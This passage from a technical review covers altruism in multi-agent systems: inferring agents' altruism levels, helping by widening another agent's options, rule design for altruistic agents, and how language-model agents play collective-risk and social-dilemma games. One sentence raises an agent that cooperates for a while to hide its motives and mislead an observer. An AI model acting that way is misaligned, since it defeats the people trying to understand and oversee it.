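where rᵢ is the agent's own reward and λᵢ is its level of altruism. A selfish agent has λ = 0, and an agent that wants to harm others has a negative λ. With two agents, λ = 1 describes a collective-payoff agent. The altruist of Berge equilibrium is the limiting case in which λ grows so large that the agent's own reward no longer matters.

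Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who sees each agent in two groups can recover every agent's λ exactly and its rewards up to a constant. The other agents must behave differently enough in the two groups, and all agents must play an equilibrium in which better actions are more likely but mistakes still occur. For a game with n players, adding one agent to the pool and observing three different groups is enough to see every agent at least twice.

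The proof requires perfect knowledge of equilibrium behaviour, but the practical method works from a limited record. It first estimates how each agent tends to act, then looks for rewards and altruism levels under which that behaviour would be close to the best each agent could do. It was tested on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, using four agents and 200 recorded runs. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with one. Two existing methods, tested with only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313. Another method from the same paper did nearly as well with one group (0.059) as with several (0.040), but it was less reliable in four-player games.

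The more telling test used a simulated kitchen where two of three chefs work each shift. The chefs were slightly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0. One valued deliveries, one cooking and one both. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recorded runs, then replaced one chef with an AI partner set to a chosen level of altruism. With rewards inferred from several groups, the partner helped almost as much as one that knew the true rewards, even though the recordings contained no altruistic behaviour.

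An existing method, MAMQL, did much worse. As the experimenters raised the AI partner's intended altruism, the remaining chef did no better and sometimes did worse. The partner was acting on a mistaken estimate of what the chef wanted, and more altruism made it give that estimate more weight. In the service example, too, an altruist with a poor guess gives up its own user's 8 for help that is probably useless.

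These results apply most directly to an outside observer. The model assumes that the observed agents already know each other's rewards, which agents on a shared service often do not. Villin and Dimitrakakis make this assumption because agents that were still learning about each other would keep changing their behaviour. A newcomer could therefore use the method to learn from a group whose members know each other well, but strangers could not use it to learn about each other. The tests also used simulated agents that behaved as the model assumes. An agent that cooperates for a while to hide its motives could mislead an observer who relies on the method.

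### Helping by widening another agent's options

An agent can sometimes help another agent without knowing that agent's goal. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained agents to give another agent, the "leader", as many choices as possible, reasoning that an agent with more options can usually pursue its goal better, whatever the goal is. Their most direct measure is the number of situations the leader could reach within a set number of steps. Another measure, which takes less computation, is how unpredictable the leader's next move is, on the assumption that a leader with several good options will vary its choices.

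In a small grid world, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. A helper that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future learned to stand there without knowing that the leader wanted the apple. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand beside an apple together to collect it, the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward.

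The largest gain came in a game of tag, where three helpers protected a leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader 7.55 times per episode without helpers, 6.94 times with helpers trained on the leader's reward, and 2.87 times with helpers trained to widen the leader's options. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that training on the leader's reward helped so little because that reward changed only when the leader was caught, while the measure of choice gave constant feedback. The comparison is therefore better evidence about training than about the value of knowing someone's goal. The helpers also had an advantage because no other agent could see them.

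The method can fail badly when the goal is in a place with few options. In another grid world, the apple was at the end of a narrow hallway. A helper that looked only a short way ahead but cared about later steps blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer choices inside. A helper that looked further ahead stayed out of the way. A developer would need to choose how far ahead the helper looks without knowing where the leader's goal is. Franzmeyer and colleagues also do not guarantee that giving the leader more options serves the leader's interests.

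The measure that needs less computation also requires a leader whose choices reflect the rewards it expects, so it can be inaccurate for a leader that acts irrationally. A leader one step from its goal may also have only one sensible move, which the measure would treat as a lack of options even though the leader is about to succeed. In the foraging and tag games, the helpers received this measure directly from the leader's trained policy. In ordinary use, they would have to estimate it from what the leader does.

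Suppose an agent in the service example can also offer flexible help by handing over its time for the other user to spend as they like. This is worth g whatever that user needs. An altruist hands over its time when g is greater than 10q and guesses otherwise. With g at 7 and q at 0.5, two altruists give their users 7 each instead of 5. Flexible help removes the risk of a wrong guess, but users still get less than the 8 from self-service because each altruist gives up 8 for its own user to provide 7 for the other.

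When a resource has a hard quota, an agent can most directly widen another agent's options by leaving capacity unused. This can help when only one agent does it, but if every agent does, the pool sits idle again.

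## Designing rules for altruistic agents whose preferences the designer does not know

An operator whose altruistic agents leave a pool idle can change the rules. In the pool game, the three agents reach the best outcome when the minimum request is 2 units, but an operator can choose this minimum only if it knows the payoffs. Implementation theory studies how to design rules without knowing the agents' preferences. It usually assumes that the agents know one another's preferences, and the goal is to find rules under which every equilibrium gives an acceptable outcome, whatever those preferences are.

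### Rules for two agents

In *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) imagines an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Their rankings of the fuels depend on how much they care about the future, which they know but the authority does not.

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
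| 2 | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Asking them for the state doesn't work, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and would always report state 2, while Bob would always report state 1. Instead, the authority lets Alice choose a row and Bob a column.

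| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: bottom** | nuclear | gas |

Suppose both are selfish. In state 1, Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, and Alice then prefers top, so they get oil. In state 2, Alice does better with bottom, Bob then prefers right, and they get gas. Neither state has another Nash equilibrium, so the authority gets what it wants without learning the state.

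The two tables also show that these rules fail with altruists. Starting from oil in state 1, Alice switches to bottom to give Bob nuclear power, his favourite. Bob then switches to right to give Alice gas. Alice switches to top because Bob prefers coal to gas, and Bob switches to left to give Alice oil again. Neither state has a Berge equilibrium in pure strategies. The designer can fix this by letting Alice choose the column and Bob the row, so that each controls the choice the other would have made out of self-interest. Savva and colleagues prove that this swap works in general, so with two agents a designer can achieve exactly the same goals whether the agents are altruistic or selfish.

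A goal here is a list of acceptable outcomes for each state, where a state is a combination of everyone's preferences. Rules implement the goal if, in every state, each acceptable outcome comes from some equilibrium and no equilibrium produces any other outcome.

### The cross-profile bound

With three or more agents, the swap no longer works, because several agents share control over what each one gets. Suppose that some rules still implement a goal among Berge players. Then for each state and each acceptable outcome, there is an equilibrium that produces that outcome. Now let each agent play its part from a different equilibrium, as if the agents disagreed about the state. The rules must still produce some outcome. Savva and colleagues prove the cross-profile bound, which is that no agent can prefer this outcome to that of the equilibrium its part came from, judged by its preferences in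 that equilibrium's state. The bound holds because the agent has kept its part and only the others have changed theirs, and in a Berge equilibrium no change by the others can help it.

In their example, three agents have the following rankings of outcomes x, y and z in two states, A and B.

| Rank | Agent 1, A | Agent 2, A | Agent 3, A | Agent 1, B | Agent 2, B | Agent 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
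| 1 | x | z | y | y | z | y |
| 2 | y | x | x | z | y | z |
| 3 | z | y | z | x | x | x |

The designer wants to accept every weakly Pareto efficient outcome and no others. In state A, each of the three outcomes x, y and z is somebody's favourite, so all three are acceptable. In state B, everyone ranks x last, so only y and z are acceptable.

Let agent 1 play its part in the equilibrium that gives z in state A, agent 2 its part in the one that gives x in state A, and agent 3 its part in the one that gives z in state B. The rules must now produce x, y or z:

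- If they produce x, agent 1 is better off than in its own scenario, because it prefers x to z in state A.
- If they produce z, agent 2 is better off, because it prefers z to x in state A.
- If they produce y, agent 3 is better off, because it prefers y to z in state B.

Each possibility violates the bound, so no rules implement the goal.

State A alone produces the contradiction, although the paper uses both states. Agent 1 ranks z last in state A, so its strategy in the equilibrium for z forces the outcome to be z, while agent 2's strategy in the equilibrium for x rules z out. Even a designer who knew the preferences perfectly would therefore fail, because the rules must make x, y and z all equilibrium outcomes. Few operators need that, since one efficient outcome in each state is normally enough.

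### The dictatorship theorem

The main theorem holds for any number of agents and assumes that each may have any strict ranking of the outcomes (one without ties). If a goal accepts only weakly efficient outcomes, and some rules implement it in pure Berge equilibrium, then the goal is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed agent gets its favourite outcome in every state.

Savva and colleagues prove it by contradiction, supposing that no agent is a dictator. Then for each agent there is a state in which the goal accepts an outcome, called the agent's target, that this agent does not rank first. They first show that no single outcome can beat every agent's target when each agent judges by its own state.

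To see why, let each agent play its part in the equilibrium that leads to its target, and call the result w. By the cross-profile bound, no agent prefers w to its target. Suppose that in a new state each agent ranks first everything it preferred to its target, then w, then the rest. While an agent keeps its part, the others cannot bring about any outcome it ranks above w, so w is the best they can give it. So the combination is a Berge equilibrium in the new state, and w must satisfy the goal there. But if there were an outcome that every agent preferred to its own target, every agent would prefer that outcome to w in the new state, and w would not be weakly efficient.

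The second step is to construct a state that breaks this restriction. For each agent, we pick an outcome that the agent prefers to its target. By the first step, these outcomes cannot all be the same. Suppose there are three agents and the outcomes picked for them are a, b and c. We consider a state in which the agents rank these three outcomes above all others, as follows.

| Rank | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
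|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | a | b |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | a | b | c |

Efficiency requires the goal to accept a, b or c. If it accepts a, then a can become the new target of agents 1 and 3, who both prefer b to a. Agent 2 keeps its old target and also prefers b to it. Every agent then prefers b to its own target, which the first step ruled out. The same argument works if the goal accepts b or c, and Savva and colleagues extend it to other numbers of agents and picks.

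They conclude that the efficient goals that rules can implement for altruists are exactly the dictatorial ones. For three or more agents, their bound implies a stronger result that the paper does not mention, which is that no rules can implement any efficient goal on this domain, even a dictatorial one. Suppose agent 1 is the dictator. In one state its favourite is a, which agent 2 ranks last. In another its favourite is b, which agent 3 ranks last. If agent 2 plays its part from the first state and agent 3 plays its part from the second, the bound requires the outcome to be both a and b, which is impossible.

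### Why selfish agents give the designer more room

Maskin explains why a third agent helps a designer who faces selfish agents. The rules have to discourage agents from deviating from the equilibrium, which is easier if the designer can tell who deviated. Suppose that in equilibrium all three agents report the same state. If one report differs from the other two, the designer can assume that its sender deviated and choose an outcome that gives this agent no gain. With only two agents, the designer can't tell from differing reports which one deviated.

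When agents are altruistic, the designer cannot tell from a single dissenting report who deviated, because a Berge equilibrium must withstand joint changes by all agents but one. If agents 1 and 2 report state A and agent 3 reports state B, agent 3 may have changed its report, or agents 1 and 2 may have changed theirs together for agent 3's benefit. The designer has to choose an outcome that discourages both. This problem arises in altruistic groups of any size, whereas with selfish agents it arises only when there are two.

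Anything a designer can implement with altruists, it can also implement with selfish agents. Under rules that work for altruists, if agent i keeps its part in an equilibrium, nothing the others do can give it a better outcome than the equilibrium one. A designer facing three or more selfish agents can offer agent i a menu of the outcomes the others could give it in this way whenever agent i alone deviates, so it gains nothing by deviating. Savva and colleagues show that such menus also meet the other conditions for Nash implementation, which John Moore and Rafael Repullo identified in 1990.

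Selfish agents can implement some goals that altruists cannot. One is to accept the favourites of agents 2 and 3. Selfish agents can implement it with Maskin's king-maker rule, under which agent 1 names agent 2 or agent 3 as king and the king picks the outcome. Altruists who play this game have no pure equilibrium unless all three share a favourite, because any two agents can bring about any outcome, whatever the third chooses. No other rule works either. Suppose that a is agent 2's favourite and b is agent 3's, while agent 1 ranks b last and agent 3 ranks a last. In an equilibrium for b, the others do their best for agent 1 and it still gets its worst outcome, so its choice must force b. Agent 3's choice in an equilibrium for a must force a for the same reason. Both can't hold, because the two agents could make those choices together.

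Savva and colleagues call this loss the "altruism tax" and write that Berge behaviour has "no institutional value whatsoever" to a designer. That claim goes further than their proofs, which compare the goals a designer could fully implement if it were free to choose any rules. Operators often have to work within an existing game, and in a prisoner's dilemma altruists still do better.

### What changes when the demands are weaker

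Full implementation excludes every bad equilibrium, including ones that agents are unlikely to play. An operator that needs only one good equilibrium can use a simple rule, which follows from the definitions. The operator sets a default allocation, such as equal shares, and asks every agent to report everyone's preferences. If the reports match, the operator picks an efficient outcome that, according to the reports, nobody likes less than the default. If they don't match, the default applies.

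If all agents tell the truth and one agent keeps its report, the others can only change the outcome to the default, which is no better for that agent. Honesty is therefore a Berge equilibrium. For the same reason it is also a Nash equilibrium, so the operator does not need to know whether its agents are altruists. There are also bad equilibria. If everyone reports that all agents like the default best, they get the default, even if they would all prefer something else. No change that leaves at least one of these reports in place can alter this.

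The theorem also depends on agents being able to change their reports jointly. Suppose three agents face two schedules, and the operator wants the one that most of them prefer. This goal is efficient and has no dictator, so by the theorem no rules can implement it for Berge players. The rules below implement it for altruists who change their reports one at a time. Unilateral support equilibrium describes such agents. These rules do not come from a published source. Each agent again reports everyone's preferences.

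1. If all three reports match, the operator picks the schedule that the reported majority prefers.
2. If one report differs, its sender may switch the schedule, but only if the two matching reports say that their senders both prefer the current one.
3. If all three reports differ, the agent that names the largest number picks the schedule.

When all reports are true, a lone agent can switch only to a schedule that both of the others like less, so it cannot help either of them. If all three make the same false report and get the minority's schedule, at least two agents are reported as preferring that schedule. At least one of those two actually prefers the other schedule, and the third agent can help it by switching. If the reports do not all match, at least two agents could each win the number contest, so every agent has another agent that could give it its favourite. The outcome is then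 an equilibrium only if it is everyone's favourite. Savva and colleagues use such a contest, as theorists often do in proofs, but no operator would want one in practice.

The remaining assumption is that agents may have any strict preferences. Savva and colleagues give an exception in one-to-one matching markets, where each participant gets at most one partner. A matching is stable if no two participants would both prefer each other to what they have now. If every participant always ranks being single last, a designer can implement the set of stable matchings among Berge players. The cross-profile bound does not prevent this, because nobody prefers an outcome in which everyone is single to their own target.

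Their characterisation of Berge implementation leads to a more general result, which the paper does not state. Maskin proved that with three or more selfish agents, a designer can implement any goal that meets two conditions:

- *Monotonicity*: an acceptable outcome stays acceptable in a new state unless it falls below some other outcome in somebody's ranking.
- *No veto power*: an outcome is acceptable if all agents, or all but one, rank it first.

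Suppose there is also an outcome, such as shutting down the service for everyone, that every agent in every state likes less than any outcome the goal might accept. The designer can then respond to most conflicting reports with a shutdown, which satisfies the bound, and Maskin's two conditions become sufficient for altruists as well. The goal of accepting every weakly efficient outcome meets both conditions. The designer can't achieve this goal in the example with x, y and z, but can after adding a shutdown that everyone always ranks last.

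### Other kinds of cooperative agents

Agents that cooperate for reasons other than altruism can make the designer's task easier. *Kantian optimization* (Roemer, 2012) studies people who put effort into a shared resource with diminishing returns and who differ in how they value income and effort. If each person receives output in proportion to effort, every Kantian equilibrium in which everyone contributes is Pareto efficient, and the designer does not need to know anyone's preferences. With a finite number of selfish people, no rule for dividing the output guarantees efficiency.

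In the pool game, for example, suppose that each agent's payoff also falls with the number of units x it uses, by x² for agent 1 and by 2x² for each of the other two, and that the operator does not know these amounts. Kantian agents who consider multiplying all requests by the same factor ask for 2, 1 and 1 units and get payoffs of 12, 6 and 6. Selfish agents ask for about 2.3, 1.4 and 1.4 units and get about 10.7, 5.8 and 5.8.

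Roemer's result does not contradict the dictatorship theorem, because it assumes an economic structure for preferences that the theorem does not. Savva and colleagues leave open what a designer can achieve with Kantian agents who may rank outcomes in any way. According to *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026), Kantian play is no longer better for everyone than Nash play once inequality passes a threshold. *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) shows that minimum actions can make any efficient outcome in which everyone participates a Kantian equilibrium. But a designer who does not know the payoffs cannot use this method, because the minimums are calculated from them.

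*Behavioral Mechanism Design* (Kucuksenel, 2012) studies a designer who chooses among mechanisms that no alternative would improve on for everyone. It finds that the more the agents care about others' well-being, the closer these mechanisms bring the supply of public goods to the efficient level. This result differs from the altruism tax because altruism here is part of the agents' preferences and because, as Savva and colleagues point out, the designer needs only some of the equilibria to be good. *Efficient incentives* (2024) also reports a positive result, for agents who may be altruistic, selfish or spiteful.

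### Writing allocation rules for a shared service

The dictatorship theorem does not directly cover an operator that divides computing time among agents who each care only about their own user's share. Such an agent always wants more for its user and is indifferent between allocations that give its user the same amount, so most strict rankings cannot occur. Maskin notes that no veto power holds automatically when three or more agents divide goods, because no two of them can both get the largest possible share. If the operator's goal is also monotonic and always gives every user something of value, the shutdown argument applies, and the operator can implement the goal even with Berge players.

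Applying any of these results to language-model agents requires some extrapolation. The proofs assume that agents know one another's preferences and settle exactly on a pure equilibrium, which agents on a shared service may not do. An operator that also controls the agents' instructions could tell them to represent only their own users when dealing with the allocator and to help each other elsewhere. In theory the operator would lose nothing, since it can achieve every goal with selfish agents that it can achieve with altruistic ones, but agents trained to be helpful might not keep the two roles separate.

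The threat of a shutdown removes bad equilibria only if agents believe that the operator will carry it out. But if the operator does, a single garbled report could stop the service for everyone. Falling back on equal shares instead would make such errors much less harmful, but agents could then get stuck with equal shares when they would all prefer a different division.

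## How language-model agents behave in shared-resource games

No experiment seems to have tested Berge equilibrium directly yet, either on people or on language models. Haller knew of none in 2024, and later studies of language-model agents compare the agents' play with Nash equilibrium or with the highest total payoff. However, some of these studies state their payoff rules in full, so a reader can work out the Berge equilibria and compare them with what the agents did.

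### Six players and a common target

The most useful study here, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), ran 3,950 games with five commercial models. In each game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, all players keep what they did not contribute. If it holds less, they all lose it with probability p, decided by a single draw for the whole group. Players see every past contribution but cannot send messages.

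If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player expects 40(1 − p), which is 36 when p is 0.1 and 4 when p is 0.9. The two plans have the same expected payoff at p = 1/2. The group does best to contribute nothing when p is lower and to reach exactly 120 when p is higher.

The Berge equilibria below follow from the payoff rule and do not come from a published source. The analysis treats each player's total over the ten rounds as a single choice. If one player's total is fixed below 40, the other five can always reach the target, because they can contribute up to 200 units. When p is above zero, reaching the target is the best they can do for that player, and any surplus beyond 120 does not change its payoff. A player that contributes all 40 keeps nothing regardless of what the others do. The Berge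 equilibria at any positive risk are therefore exactly the outcomes in which the pool reaches or exceeds 120.

| Risk p | Nash equilibrium | Highest total payoff | Kantian choice | Berge equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody contributes | nobody contributes | 0 each | every outcome |
| between 0 and 1/2 | nobody contributes | nobody contributes | 0 each | any pool of 120 or more |
| between 1/2 and 1 | nobody contributes, or a pool of exactly 120 with no player above 40p | a pool of exactly 120 | 20 each | any pool of 120 or more |

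The Berge prediction is the only one that stays the same at every positive risk. It is also so permissive that all six players giving away everything is a Berge equilibrium, though each ends with nothing. Vaisman's condition rules out such outcomes, because a player that contributes nothing can guarantee itself 40(1 − p). A Berge–Vaisman equilibrium at positive risk therefore needs a pool of at least 120 in which no player contributes more than 40p. Six players who each contribute less than 20 cannot reach 120, so no such equilibrium exists at positive risks below 1/2. At a risk of exactly 1/2, the only Berge–Vaisman equilibrium is the equal split of 20 each.

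Unilateral support is weaker here too. If nobody contributes, one player can add at most 40 units, which is too little to save anyone. Altruists that each consider only their own contribution could therefore contribute nothing, even though five of them together could protect the sixth.

These predictions would change for players whose contributions depend on what others have already contributed. For example, if a player stops contributing once the target is sure to be met, the others could help it by contributing early.

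### Contributions that ignore the risk

In the main experiment, six copies of one model played together at eleven risk levels from 0 to 1, with ten games at each level. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every positive risk level, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more. Huynh and colleagues compare these results with an earlier experiment with people, in which half the groups reached the target at a risk of 0.9 and none did at 0.1.

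| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Players paying 2 in every round | Games reaching the target | Share of best payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 17% | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 99.7% | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 72% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4% | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 2% | 100% | 80% |

Flat contributions fit the Berge prediction better than the other results in the first table. Groups of Claude, Gemini and Grok agents almost always reached the target, even at low risk, where reaching it costs the group more than it saves. Qwen agents did not fit the prediction, because they contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then almost all contributed nothing in the last. Their groups nearly always missed the target, which they would have reached by contributing 2 units again.

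The games at zero risk suggest that a fixed habit of contributing, rather than concern for others, explains the flat contributions. With no risk, players keep their savings whether or not the pool fills up, so a contribution helps nobody and reduces the contributor's own savings. Every outcome is then a Berge equilibrium, but only because no player can help another. An altruist has no reason to contribute, yet four of the five models contributed about as much as they did at other risk levels. Grok agents also kept contributing after the pool had reached 120, when further units were wasted.

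GPT-5.6 Luna behaved most like an altruist that also serves its own user when nobody else is affected. It paid nothing at zero risk and about 20 at every positive risk. But a selfish player who strongly dislikes risk would do the same, since missing the target could leave it with nothing. Huynh and colleagues calculate that, on a standard scale where 0 means indifference to risk, a player needs a value of at least 0.85 to prefer keeping 20 for certain when p is 0.1.

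Changing the prompt helps separate these explanations. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach its target. Neutral wording made little difference to most models, which still paid at zero risk. Another version added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

| Average contribution with this goal stated | Zero risk | Risk of 0.1 | Risk of 0.9 |
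|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude and Gemini agents stopped paying at zero risk but still paid the full share at a risk of 0.1. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the equal share at high risk, roughly as a selfish player with little dislike of risk would. Its earlier payments at low risk therefore probably did not come from caution about its own money alone. They may have come from concern for the group or from the suggestion of a target. The results don't show which, because the agents were never given the goal of helping the group.

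The original prompt also included a hint that the target meant an average of 2 units per player per round. Deleting this hint did not reduce any model's contributions. Qwen agents raised theirs from 18.4 to 34.7 units, so they now reached the target but contributed more than necessary. Grok agents gave away all 40 units and ended with nothing, which made their play the worst form of Berge equilibrium.

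In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the agents whether contributing 2 in every round and reaching the target paid more than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT agents mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions did not.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found a similar gap between how models respond to preference tests and how they play. The study gave models 24 personas with different priorities and estimated how much weight the models placed on their own payoff, others' payoffs, equality and the environment. Estimates from 15 standard preference tests did not consistently predict what the models did in a public-goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared-resource game, but estimates from one game helped to predict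 play in the others. The method also allows for short planning horizons, random lapses and a tendency to repeat the last action, so it does not have to attribute every contribution to generosity.

### Scripted partners and mixed groups

Six copies of a model that always contributes its share look the same as six copies that respond skilfully to each other. To tell the two cases apart, Huynh and colleagues placed one agent among five scripted players in 1,000 games. The agent did not know that the others followed a script.

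The group can't reach the target if the others always pay 0, and the others reach it by themselves if they always pay 4. In both cases the agent's money helps nobody, so a selfish agent should keep it and an altruist has no reason to give it. The agent needs a few rounds to learn this, so the fairest test is how much it pays after the earlier rounds have settled whether the group will reach the target.

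| Units paid after the outcome was settled | Others always pay 0 | Others always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Three models stopped contributing almost completely, so their habit of contributing has limits. Qwen and Grok agents kept contributing, although no belief about the other players could make this worthwhile. Arithmetic errors may explain some of the wasted contributions, because the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up.

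The test is sharper when five partners always contribute 2 units, because the agent's 20 units then decide whether the group succeeds. An altruist contributes them at any positive risk, while a risk-neutral selfish agent does so only when p is at least 1/2. No model's total contribution changed by more than 2 units between low and high risk. Gemini agents always completed the pool, as altruists would, while Qwen agents nearly always left it short by skipping the last contribution. Across all the scripted games, agents played a perfect selfish best response in only 186, and in each of those the best response was the equal share they tended to contribute anyway.

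The equal split leaves no room for error in groups that mix two models. When a group entered the final round needing exactly one equal share from each agent, Qwen agents paid nothing 92% of the time and Gemini agents 0.1% of the time. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Payments that would bring the pool to 120 or to 122 are both Berge equilibria, but only a pool headed for 122 can lose one payment of 2 and still reach the target. Groups of Claude or Grok agents, which paid more than their share, could include a Qwen agent and still succeed.

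Excess contributions also led others to contribute less. In groups with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units on average, and Claude and Gemini agents contributed less than 20 because they stopped once the pool was full. An altruist could also stop at that point without harming anyone, so stopping is not clear evidence of selfishness.

### Which models spread when users copy success

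The hardest of the three stability tests described earlier is whether cooperative agents survive when others copy whoever earns most. Huynh and colleagues ran this test with payoffs from their mixed groups. In their simulation, an agent compares its payoff with a randomly chosen agent's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to adopt the other's model. New models enter rarely, so each one either takes over or disappears before the next arrives.

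All players in a group face the same pool and the same draw, so a player who contributes less than the others always earns more than they do. When the whole population is one group of six, selection therefore favours the model that contributes least relative to its partners, which is Qwen. At a risk of 0.9, groups formed by selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random.

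With 30 agents randomly regrouped into sixes, selection instead favoured Gemini's equal-share habit at risks of 0.5 and 0.9. A Qwen agent that makes its group fail still does better than its own partners, but it now does worse than Gemini agents in groups that succeed. A population of seven or eight agents was enough to produce this change. At a risk of 0.1, selection favoured Qwen in both population sizes because failure does little harm at that risk.

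The result somewhat supports the idea that cooperation can survive without altruists recognising each other, but it is sensitive to the method. Gemini lost its advantage under weak selection and when one of the competing models was removed. Huynh and colleagues also cite less encouraging work. Willis and colleagues found that copying successful strategies drove larger groups to selfish outcomes in a simpler collective-risk game. In another experiment, prompts that evolved through competition between individuals collapsed into defection, while those that evolved through competition between groups stayed cooperative.

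### Why some experiments find defection

The agents in the collective-risk game cooperated even when it was pointless, but Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found almost no cooperation in four standard dilemmas. These were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the player who names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense. In all four games, the only Berge equilibrium in pure strategies is for everyone to choose the most cooperative action.

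The study tested six models or settings, all from 2025 or earlier, and instructed each agent to maximise its own points. When agents played a game once, all except GPT-4o defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned at length. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in several ways:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds.
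- *Reputation*: players change partners every round but can see what a new partner did before, and in one version also what that partner's earlier partners did.
- *Mediation*: a player may let a mediator act for it, knowing in advance how the mediator will respond to who has delegated.
- *Contracts*: players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

The agents themselves designed and voted on the mediators and contracts. Scores run from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average score after a simulation in which better-performing models became more common.

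| Rules | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partners only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract can make cooperation the better choice for a selfish player. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector transfer 2 to the cooperator, the defector keeps 1 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Neither has to care about the other, so selection no longer works against cooperation.

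Contracts helped some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 under them because it was sometimes too generous, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would get if everyone cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that all the mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation can support cooperation in a demanding kind of equilibrium, if repeated games are likely enough to continue. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the proof does not show which one agents will reach. With reputation, agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which is the opposite of what they must do for reputation to work.

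The agents in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* cooperated much more. In one game, agents bid for network capacity, pay their bids, and receive shares in proportion to them. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, both bid 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium and earn 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1 instead, they receive the same shares but earn 0.9 each. Over ten rounds, Gemini Pro agents lowered their bids together and approached the highest total payoff.

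Much of this behavior came from the prompt, which explained that cutting all bids by the same factor would leave the shares unchanged and lower everyone's costs. It also recommended a low bid as a signal and high bids as punishment. The explanation uses the form of Kantian reasoning in which all players multiply their actions by a common factor, and the recommendation is conditional cooperation. A Berge altruist would instead bid nothing whenever the other agent makes a positive bid, because that helps the other agent most. A Berge equilibrium therefore leaves all the capacity to one agent, as in the pool of computing time.

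The same study's second game is the pool game with two agents and 15 in place of 12. Both agents began at the Nash request of 5 units. One cut its request to 4, the other followed a round later, and by the fifth round both requested 3.75, which gives the highest total payoff and an equal split. The study describes each agent by the weight it places on the other's payoff. This weight rose to 1, the value for a collective-payoff agent, and the agents' play again did not resemble the Berge equilibrium in which one agent withdraws. However, the weight only summarizes one request per round, so it cannot distinguish real concern for the other agent from strategic reciprocity.

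Behaviour in later rounds favours the second explanation. When the experimenters made one agent request 5.625 units, the other raised its own request to 5. After the first agent cut back to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75. Near the end of the game, one agent increased its request to 4.5, and in the final round play returned to a selfish best response. An agent that valued the other's payoff in itself would have no reason to become selfish just because no future rounds remained.

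The two studies agree where their conditions match. Agents given the one-round prompt in the network study settled at the Nash equilibrium, just as the agents in single dilemmas defected, and agents in both studies cooperated more when they met repeatedly. In the collective-risk game, contributing an equal share can be a selfish best response when the risk is above 1/2, whereas cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma means passing up a gain. The game's original prompt also gave the players a group target without telling them what to maximise.

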